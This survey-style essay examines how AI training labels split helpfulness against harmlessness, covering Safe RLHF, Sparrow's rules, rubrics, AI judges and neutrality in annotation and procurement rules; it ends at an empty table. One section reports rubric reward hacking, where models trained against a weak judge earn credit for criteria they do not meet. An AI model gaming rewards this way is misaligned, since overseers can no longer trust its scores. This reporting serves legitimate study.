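In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

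The researchers trained two models on these labels. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings to score more harmful answers higher, and from the safety marks to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. This gives the cost model a natural zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks, so designers can set an absolute limit on cost. The researchers then tuned the language model to maximise reward while keeping its cost within that limit.

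Annotators agreed with one another on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the safety comparisons, but on 61.65% when the researchers asked for a single overall preference between responses from the same round. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels they sampled, but less than 80% of the overall ones.

Some of the disagreement over the combined question probably arose because annotators weighed helpfulness against safety differently, and neither narrow question involves that trade-off. But annotators still often disagreed on the narrow questions. If disagreements about helpfulness and safety were unrelated, two annotators would agree on both questions only 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.6653). In early discussions with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues also learned that people could struggle with "artificially decoupled" criteria, and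 they wrote two guides to explain them.

In the sleeping-pill pair, response A scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness, and response B scores 4 and 8. Suppose the designers set a minimum harmlessness score of 5. Both responses qualify, and A wins because it is more helpful. If they raise the minimum to 6, they exclude A and B wins. If they raise it to 9, only a plain refusal qualifies. The result depends on the minimum the designers choose, so nobody has to state a trade-off weight. Unlike a trade-off weight, a minimum doesn't account for how much more helpful the excluded response is.

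The real procedure is less strict. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to stay within the limit but could not easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. To enforce this, the training procedure maximises

reward − λ × cost,

and raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit and lowers it whenever the cost is under. This brings back the trade-off weight under another name. If cost is just harmlessness with the sign reversed, the formula favours A when λ is below 1.33, the same threshold as for an annotator's k. The designers choose the limit, and training finds a λ that meets it.

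With a limit on the average, the answer to one prompt can also depend on the answers to others. Suppose average harmlessness has to be at least 6 and there is one other prompt. If the answer to that prompt scores 9, the model can answer the sleeping-pill question with A, because the average is 7. If it scores 6, the average with A is 5.5, so the model has to answer with B.

Dai and colleagues set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at a stricter −3 in the next two. They list these values among the technical settings, next to the learning rates. After three rounds, annotators marked 2.45% of the model's answers as harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the answers more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable λ, but none did as well on the two criteria combined when GPT-4 judged the answers.

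Designers can also let users set the weight of each judgement after training. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on helpfulness labels and another on the same labels reversed. They subtracted the second copy's parameters from the first's to get a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and did the same for harmlessness. Users can add any multiple of each vector to the original model within seconds, without retraining it.

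With both multiples set to 1, their version of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on helpfulness than one trained with Safe RLHF (2.00 against 1.58) but lower on harmlessness (3.25 against 5.44). The scores came from models that Dai and colleagues had built. Equal multiples don't necessarily give helpfulness and harmlessness equal influence, because how much each multiple changes the model depends on the labels and the training. If other people are the ones at risk, a user who turns harmlessness down may also be deciding for them.

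### One rule at a time

A year before Safe RLHF split the verdict in two, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had split it much further in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could look up evidence on Google. In one task, annotators chose the best of several responses. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had.

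To find out whether specific rules help, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make an earlier model misbehave. About half the conversations targeted a specific rule and the rest a general rule against harmful statements. Other annotators then judged whether the conversations broke the rules. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier that considered one rule at a time ranked a conversation that broke a rule above one that broke no rules 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only to detect harm in general.

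The general rule was still useful for finding gaps in the list. In at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted it (about 3%), people found harms that no specific rule covered. All of these harms involved misinformation or hazardous information.

Annotators considered one rule at a time, so their answers don't show how much each rule should count. The designers decided that with a formula. During tuning, Sparrow's reward was the sum of a preference score and the plain average of the rule scores, after rescaling, so threatening someone counted no more than claiming to have opinions. When Sparrow wrote several answers and picked the best, it used a geometric mean of the rule scores, which penalises a single bad violation more heavily. If a response has a 1% chance of complying with one of 23 rules and is certain to comply with the others, its plain average is 0.96 and its geometric mean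 is 0.82.

A specific rule still needs interpreting. Sparrow's rule against financial advice allows general answers about investment. If the rule on medical advice had a similar exception, an annotator would have to decide whether A's general guidance on sleeping pills was advice or information.

Medical advice was one of five areas where training did not make Sparrow better at resisting attempts to make it break the rules. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that Sparrow often found convincing medical sources online. They also note that many people who chose the best response had never done the rule task, and may have picked rule-breaking answers without realising. If different people answer the separate questions, one person's label can reward a response that another's penalises.

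### Ratings, reasons and stated criteria

Designers can also ask one person for both an overall choice and ratings of separate qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, said how much better it was, and wrote down why.

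Designers have to weight the five ratings to combine them into one reward. They can publish the weights and change them without collecting new labels. The extra ratings did not improve the reward models, though. On the original RewardBench test, a model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4, slightly below the 93.0 of a model trained on helpfulness alone, which needed no weights.

The written reasons didn't help either. A model trained to write out an annotator's reasons before naming the winner scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues had only about 6,600 pairs and let annotators write freely, and they caution that more structured reasons could give a different result. Annotators who write reasons still set the weights themselves, and their explanations may hint at those weights, but not reliably, as Wu's swapped responses showed.

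For the test in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects, annotators read each prompt and wrote criteria for judging the responses. Three people then decided which response was better by each criterion, or whether they were tied. For the sleeping-pill question, one criterion might be "gives practical detail", which favours A, and another "discourages people from treating themselves", which favours B. Both labels can be right because each applies to only one criterion. Whoever uses the reward model makes the trade-off when they supply a criterion.

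The three annotators, all doctoral students in computer science, did not always agree, even with a stated criterion. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then another 15% because the preferences conflicted.

The criteria in the training data came from a different process, in which GPT-4o read pairs of responses from existing datasets and wrote a criterion that would favour one response in each pair. Other models then checked that the criterion fitted. A reward model can learn from these examples how to apply a criterion, but they are not evidence of what the original annotators valued, because GPT-4o wrote each criterion to justify a choice.

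### Principles and rubrics for AI judges

Written criteria are most common where a language model does the judging. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that Constitutional AI uses the same fixed principles for every task. Anyone with the list can read the criteria, and designers can change a sentence and relabel a whole dataset cheaply.

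The designers can't look up the weights, however, because a list of principles doesn't usually contain any. If one principle favours A and another favours B, the judge resolves the conflict using whatever priorities it learned in training, so the designers have replaced an annotator's unknown k with a model's. They can at least estimate the model's priorities by running it on thousands of pairs, as Buyl and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

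A rubric can include the weights. In the method that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model reads a prompt with a good reference answer and writes between seven and 20 criteria for that prompt. It puts each in one of four categories, to which the researchers assigned weights by hand: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9). A response earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it. A second model checks the response against each criterion, and the reward is

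(total weight of the criteria it meets) / (total weight of all the criteria).

A short rubric for the sleeping-pill question might look like this.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how people usually come off the pill | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Warns about the risks | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Urges the user to see a doctor | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
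| Avoids encouraging the user to stop unsupervised | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Is clear | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | | 2.0/3.6 = 0.56 | 1.9/3.6 = 0.53 |

Response A wins narrowly. If the model that wrote the rubric had classed seeing a doctor as essential, B would have won with 2.2/3.9 (0.56) to A's 2.0/3.9 (0.51). The designers chose the numbers and a language model chose the category, so perhaps nobody considered how the two combine for this question.

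Another drawback of adding up weights, described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. In the example, a clear response that warns about the risks, recommends a doctor and doesn't encourage the user to stop alone earns 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. It beats both A and B without meeting the only essential criterion. Designers can instead set a kind of floor by grouping criteria and giving credit only if a response meets all of them, but they have to decide which criteria belong in the group.

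Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the criteria and categories and asking for a single overall score. This score did better than the fixed weights, which they describe as more controllable but sometimes brittle. However, it hides the weights again. *RUBAS* (2026), which uses rubrics to make AI agents safer, reports that readable weights need not worsen results much. Fixed weights and weights that the judge wrote for each task gave similar results on three models, differing by at most 3 points on safety and 1 point on usefulness. The researchers kept the fixed weights because they were simpler and easier to reproduce.

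Other systems learn the weights from people's overall choices. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for emotional support. The model gets a higher reward if its rubric favours the response people preferred, and if it gives the most weight to the kind of support that response used most. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge on ordinary comparison labels. A designer can read the resulting rubrics, but their weights reflect whatever trade-offs the annotators made.

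Checking a response against a criterion takes judgement too. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak AI judge to train a small model on medical questions, and had three much stronger models check the judge's decisions. As training went on, the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge but rejected by all three stronger models rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

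The judges made three types of mistake, about equally often. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or made a related but different point. For example, a judge might accept "withdrawal can be unpleasant" as meeting a criterion that requires a warning about seizures. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, but in similar proportions.

### Who sets the weights

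In most of these methods, someone other than the annotator decides how to weigh the criteria against each other. The last row of the table refers to published model specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec, whose "chain of command" sets an order of authority without numerical weights.

| Method | Who sets the trade-off | Can people read and change it? | What judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
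| Reward and cost models | Designers, through the limit on cost | One number; changing it means retraining | Whether an answer is safe, and which of two is more harmful |
| Preference vectors | Whoever runs the model | Two numbers, adjustable in seconds | How much of each quality is enough |
| Sparrow's rules | Designers, through the averaging formula | Yes, but changing it means retraining | Whether a response breaks a rule |
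| Attribute ratings | Designers, by weighting the ratings | Yes, without new labels | What counts as, say, 3 out of 5 for helpfulness |
| Written reasons | Each annotator | Only as far as the reasons reveal it | Everything in the overall choice |
| Stated criteria | Whoever supplies the criterion | Yes, each time they use the reward model | Which response meets it better |
| Constitutional AI | The AI judge | The principles but not their weights | What each principle implies and which prevails |
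| Rubric with fixed weights | Designers set the numbers, and a model assigns the categories | Yes | Whether a response meets each criterion |
| Rubric with an overall score | The AI judge | The criteria but not how the judge combines them | How to combine the criteria |
| Published specification | The company | Anyone can read the order; the company can revise it | Which rule a request falls under |

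When designers set a number, they can publish it, defend it and revise it. That is better than leaving the trade-off implicit in thousands of labels, but people who disagree about how to label the sleeping-pill pair will also disagree about whether the floor should be 5 or 6.

Annotators also lose influence when the verdict is split. In a pooled dataset, annotators who care more about safety shift the scores slightly with every conflict pair they label. When they are asked only which response is safer, the data doesn't record how much they think safety should count, unless designers ask separately. A company could put that question to a representative panel or to its users, but these methods don't require it.

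### The case for one overall label

An overall label takes less work to collect than rubric scores. Lawyers in the JudgmentBench study took less than half as long to compare two documents as to score documents against a rubric. Someone also has to write the rubric first, which Yang and colleagues point out requires experts to specify in advance what quality consists of.

Experts can't always do that. Yang and colleagues cite education research in which comparisons picked up qualities that are hard to list beforehand, such as creativity and persuasiveness. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. Some of these preferences may reflect qualities the rating didn't capture, though others may only show that a five-point scale is coarse.

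A survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describes a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality with which the list's scores have no correlation. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that real lists do badly. It does suggest that a list that works for medical questions may fail for poetry.

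An annotator can also vary the weights from case to case. The same person might use a k of 3 for a question about sleeping pills and 0.2 for one about getting paint off a window frame, and their overall labels would reflect both. A fixed formula would apply the same weight to both unless its designers had anticipated the difference. Rubrics written for each prompt can vary the weights too, but a language model usually chooses those weights and the criteria.

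The main argument against collecting only overall labels is that designers can't recover the separate judgements from them. Rubric scores for two responses do imply a preference, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If designers change their minds about how much safety should count, they can recalculate a weighted sum from separate scores, but they may need to hire annotators again if they have only overall labels.

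### Which approach trains better models

In the most direct comparison, Dai and colleagues also collected overall preferences for their first round of responses and trained a model on them in the usual way. That model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This doesn't quite show that splitting works better, because Safe RLHF had extra information from the safety marks, and its designers had set a limit on harm. The annotators who gave overall preferences may also have put more weight on helpfulness. If so, the two models reflect different trade-offs, and which is better depends on k.

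Rubrics have done well compared with direct scores from AI judges. Gunjal and colleagues tested small models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. A model trained with direct scores from an AI judge got 23.9%, and one trained with scores based on a reference answer got 31.7%. A model trained with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers got 35.9%, about the same as one trained with rubrics written by people (34.8%). HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, which may have favoured the models trained with them, but rubric training also helped on a multiple-choice science test. None of these baselines was a reward model trained on human comparisons.

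Yang and colleagues cite a study in which training with checklists taught models to follow instructions better than training with preference-trained reward models did. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that an AI judge that writes criteria for each pair scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for the best open reward model that outputs a single score. Part of that lead may come from the judge itself, a model with 235 billion parameters.

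Other evidence favours comparisons. In the JudgmentBench study, the lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, but rankings based on their rubric scores correlated with that order at only 0.150. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, gives two reasons for caution. First, the researchers had created the quality levels by varying the instructions to a language model, which made every aspect of a document better or worse together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to capture. Second, nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. On US law exams, an AI judge that used a rubric to compare answers did as well as one that scored each answer separately, so designers may not have to choose between comparisons and criteria.

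Judges' accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the criteria. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o identified the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with carelessly generated ones. In another study they cite, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy on difficult pairs by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics tended to emphasise surface features like format and length, and to neglect considerations like safety.

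Even with good criteria and a good judge, scoring answers against separate criteria may miss a loss in overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with their stronger judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete by about one point, but they were less accurate and almost three points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. All the judges were AI models, so human readers might have judged the answers differently.

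Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining helpfulness ratings with preference labels. A reward model trained only on the ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences scored 93.7, and a further adjustment to its parameters raised this to 94.1.

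## Whether written instructions can make comparisons value-neutral

Someone has to write down what counts as better, whether annotators give one overall verdict or score a list of criteria. Whether this guidance can be neutral on contested questions depends on what designers mean by "neutral", because people use the word for at least four different properties.

### Four senses of neutrality

- **Agreement**: different annotators give a pair the same label.
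- **Independence**: the label doesn't depend on the annotator's own values.
- **Neutral content**: the instructions favour no contested view of what is good.
- **Neutral effects**: the trained model doesn't benefit some groups at the expense of others.

The level of agreement between annotators doesn't show whether their labels are independent of their values. If every annotator has a trade-off weight (k) of 1, they all choose the same answer to the sleeping-pill question, response A, which gives guidance on coming off the pill. They agree only because they share a value. If designers replace them with people whose k is 2, every label switches to response B, which mostly urges the user to see a doctor. Annotators who toss a coin keep their values out of the labels but agree only half the time.

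Suppose the designers add a rule that, on medical questions, annotators should choose the response that more clearly urges the user to see a doctor. Annotators with a k of 1 or 2 now all choose B, so the rule achieves agreement and independence, but it does this by overriding both weights with a priority the designers chose. Someone who thinks adults should be free to manage their own medicines would rightly object that the rule favors the opposing view. Losing the guidance in A also harms a user who can't afford a doctor more than one who can see a doctor tomorrow.

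The detailed hate-speech guidelines that Röttger and colleagues tested and China's draft standard both leave little room for the annotator's own values. But people dispute every definition of hate speech, and many reject the "socialist core values" in the Chinese standard.

Designers can measure how much labels depend on annotators' values by asking annotators about those values beforehand. In a hypothetical test, 70% of cautious annotators and 30% of the others choose response B without the instructions. With the instructions, 96% and 94% choose it, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 2. Such a test cannot show whether the instructions themselves are neutral, because a one-sided rule that everybody follows produces the same figures as a fair one.

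### Choosing criteria and ranking them

Instructions have to name criteria, and deciding which ones to name is a value judgement. Instructions that name only helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness leave out piety, loyalty and beauty, which some people look for in a good answer. Choosing neutrality as a criterion is also a value judgement. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, draw on the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility.

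The premise is true, but some value choices are uncontested. Almost everyone who asks how a pump works wants an accurate explanation, so a rule that rewards accuracy doesn't favour one person's view over another's. Instructions can be neutral among a group of people who all accept every criterion and think none is missing. The same instructions might be neutral for a group's questions about pumps but not for its questions about bereavement.

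Ranking the criteria neutrally is harder. When two criteria conflict, people who accept both can still disagree about which matters more. The evaluation rules for InstructGPT put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, which is a value judgement. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, since a k of 1 favours response A. If designers leave the criteria unranked, annotators apply their own weights, and the labels then depend on which annotators were hired.

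Designers could instead leave conflict pairs out of the data, but the reward model would still have to score both kinds of response when users ask about sleeping pills. It would extrapolate from the remaining pairs, so if the more detailed answer won most of those, detailed answers like A would probably score higher. Fisher and colleagues argue similarly that refusing to take a political position implicitly favours the stronger side.

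The argument from ranking holds only for conflict pairs. These were a minority in the safety datasets that Buyl and colleagues audited, and they may be even rarer among everyday requests.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Instructions also rely on words like "harmful", "toxic" and "respectful". Philosophers call these thick terms because people use them to both describe and evaluate something. Someone who calls a response harmful reports a likely consequence and counts it against the response. If nobody can separate the description from the evaluation, annotators can't apply the word without making a value judgement.

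Designers can make instructions depend less on annotators' values by replacing value-laden terms with descriptions, as OpenAI did when it replaced "potentially harmful" with narrower questions. A rule against mentioning doses above the maximum on a medicine's leaflet goes further, since people with very different values would apply it in much the same way. But the rule would also count against a response that mentions an overdose to warn against it. If the designers add an exception for warnings, annotators have to judge whether a passage is a warning or a hint. Choosing the description also takes a value judgement. The designers picked the leaflet's maximum because they think exceeding it is bad, and someone who writes a rule against insulting protected groups has to decide which groups to protect.

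However, people disagree about harm less than this suggests. Nearly everyone would count a withdrawal seizure as a harm, though people are more likely to disagree about whether offence, blasphemy or being treated like a child counts as one. An instruction to avoid harm is therefore close to neutral in cases like the seizure but contested in the others.

### When the rules run out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that their words clearly cover some cases but leave others unsettled. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but it may or may not exclude bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that a judge has discretion in such cases and must choose, much as a legislator would. OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains for annotators included medical advice, which plainly covers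 the sleeping-pill question but less clearly covers a question about herbal tea for insomnia. The designers could add herbal tea to the list, but a question about breathing exercises would raise the same problem.

Ronald Dworkin replied that judges can draw on principles as well as rules, such as the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. A New York court applied this principle in 1889 to stop a young man from inheriting from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills made no such exception. Dworkin argued that rules are all-or-nothing, while principles have a "dimension of weight", so one principle can outweigh another without making it invalid. He thought a judge in a hard case should look for the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole.

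If Hart is right, an annotator facing an unclear case makes a small policy decision. If Dworkin is right, the annotator should work out which response best serves the purposes behind the instructions. The label isn't value-neutral on either account, because Dworkin's judge also needs moral views to decide which justification is best.

Buyl and colleagues compare annotators with judges and find the annotators' discretion more worrying in some ways. Legal precedents develop one case at a time, so courts can review and correct them. Labelling has no built-in review, and a model can repeat what it learned from annotators across millions of conversations.

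An AI judge can avoid weighing principles against each other by considering one at a time, which the training procedure picks at random. Anthropic describes applying its constitution this way in an account that Buyl and colleagues quote. But the weight of a consideration then depends on how many principles express it, whether or not the designers intended that. Suppose four principles bear on the sleeping-pill pair, and three favour B. If each is equally likely to come up, the judge chooses B 75% of the time. If the designers add another principle about caution, the share rises to 80%.

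Written instructions can't fully replace an annotator's judgement because they have open texture, meaning that their terms don't settle every case. This mainly limits how much annotators agree and how independent the labels are of who makes them. A gap in the instructions doesn't favour anyone until an annotator decides how to fill it.

### How much evidence of harm is enough

Designers might try to avoid value judgements by relying on facts, for example by telling annotators to choose the safer response only when the other is likely to injure the user. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to doubt that this works. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal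 amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that response A would injure the user. Let H be the cost of an injury and L the cost of withholding guidance that would have been safe. The expected cost of choosing A is p × H, and the expected cost of choosing B is (1 − p) × L. B is the better choice when

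p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + H).

| How bad an injury is, compared with losing safe guidance | Choose B if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Two annotators may agree that the guidance in response A carries a 5% risk of injury but still choose differently. An annotator who thinks an injury is nine times as bad as losing the guidance chooses A, while one who thinks it is 99 times as bad chooses B. An instruction to avoid "likely" injuries leaves the threshold to each annotator, while one that gives a number sets it for all of them.

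Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave others to decide what to do. The same finding can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for acceptance would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has to accept that 5% is the right figure, and so is still accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey thought a person can have a degree of confidence in a hypothesis without accepting a further hypothesis about that confidence.

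Even if Jeffrey is right about science, his reply doesn't make comparison labels value-neutral, because an annotator who has to choose one response is making a decision. His reply does suggest a better question for designers to ask annotators, which is how likely each response is to injure someone. The designers could then set the threshold themselves, much as Safe RLHF sets a limit on harmfulness. The annotators' answers would be closer to factual reports, and the value judgement would lie in the threshold, which the designers could publish.

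### What supporters of neutrality can reply

These arguments have little force in the many comparisons where one response is correct and the other is wrong, or one is clear and the other is garbled. Annotators marked few of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as sensitive or as requests for a moral judgement, so a designer who believes that most labels are value-neutral may well be right. However, annotators might not have marked the sleeping-pill question as either, so counting the marked prompts probably underestimates how common contested trade-offs are.

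A fair procedure can also justify a rule that takes a side. If a representative panel votes for the rule about seeing a doctor, people who disagree with the rule have a reason to accept it that they wouldn't have if the company had imposed it. To get this benefit, designers have to ask the panel the right question. Coyne points out that "Which best fits company policy?" makes annotators stand-ins for the designers. Designers can instead ask them, as representatives of the community, how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and so what k should be.

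Fisher and colleagues take a related idea, neutrality of justification, from political philosophy. It requires only that the reasons for a rule don't depend on one conception of the good life being superior. A designer who tells annotators to favour caution would pass this test if the reason were that sudden withdrawal can cause seizures, but not if it were that a good life involves deferring to experts. Fisher and colleagues accept that this kind of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind it, such as tolerance. But the risk of seizures doesn't determine how much caution is enough, and the rule still applies to people who oppose it.

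Fisher and colleagues rely most on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Instructions that reward a fair account of both sides are closer to neutral than instructions that name the side to favour, even if neither is perfectly neutral. This is probably the most useful reply for designers, as long as they can measure how neutral their instructions are.

### Political neutrality as a test case

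Governments and companies have put a lot of effort into defining and measuring neutrality in politics. Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways for an AI system to approximate it:

| Approximation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | It gives related information without answering directly |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all the reasonable viewpoints |
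| Output transparency | It may take a side, but a label discloses the bias |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leanings |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's overall biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different biases |

Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation of neutrality on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, and none does well on all five. Refusal is fair and clear but unhelpful. Reasonable pluralism is fair and useful, but it can overload readers or give weak views undeserved credibility. Uniform and reflective neutrality are close to opposites. Designers therefore have to decide which of the five qualities matter most before choosing an approximation.

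People who write the instructions also have to decide which questions are open. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and treated a direct answer with no balancing as ideal. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, which counted against it. Someone who thinks some of these rights are open to reasonable dispute would consider Claude's answers more neutral. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of ideal answers was subjective.

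### The US government's rules

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Although the order requires neutrality, it takes a position in a current political dispute, because it calls DEI a dogma and its statement of purpose treats unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts.

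The neutrality principle only forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgements, and it allows those that the user asked for or can readily find out about. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

Later versions of the rule dropped the example, restored it and dropped it again. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), restated the neutrality principle for agencies without mentioning DEI. Agencies must request documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and a summary of the model. They may also request the results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Neither list names labelling instructions. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance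 for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), again named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, and reserved the GSA's right to test models with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft dropped the example but made the duty stricter, since contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance instead of making commercial efforts. The June draft also listed fine-tuning and the selection of training data among the ways a developer might introduce ideology, a list that would seem to cover training on comparison labels.

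The GSA issued the clause on September 28, 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that it replaced the earlier principles with a single duty for contractors to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on October 19, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" is gone, but FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

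The GSA had mostly given up on defining neutral content and relied instead on accuracy, a less disputed criterion. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, who said the changes reflect how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to what remained because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". "Ideological" is a thick term, so a contractor can't apply it without a view of which ideas are dogma and which are knowledge.

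### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five questions each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. An AI judge checks each response for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. It then gives the response an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1.

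Older models had worst-case scores of 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity also scored above zero. Either the judge sometimes reports bias where there is none, or these answers fall short of the standard.

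*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test that compares a model's responses to opposite requests. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts approaches a topic from two political sides, for instance by asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A model counts as even-handed if both responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, though the models ran with different settings.

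The test also measures how often responses acknowledge opposing views, and only 46% of Opus 4.1's did. The two results are compatible because a model can be even-handed by arguing each side equally well without mentioning the other. Under OpenAI's definition, one-sided coverage is also acceptable if the user asked for it. The definitions differ more when a user asks an open question.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and other AI judges agreed with it on even-handedness 92% to 94% of the time. In a similar evaluation, human judges agreed 85% of the time. The AI judges' agreement does not show that the content was neutral, since they could share a slant. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic suggests that Claude and GPT-5 may have weighted parts of the same grading prompt differently, with Claude putting more emphasis on whether the two responses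 matched in substance and presentation. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

### One prompt, different verdicts

Suppose a user asks why the typical white family in the US is wealthier than the typical Black family. Response X covers differences in income, inheritance and family structure, and adds that many scholars also point to systemic racism. Response Y is the same but doesn't mention systemic racism. Both are polite, and neither expresses an opinion of its own.

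| Standard | Choice between X and Y | How it treats a refusal |
|---|---|---|
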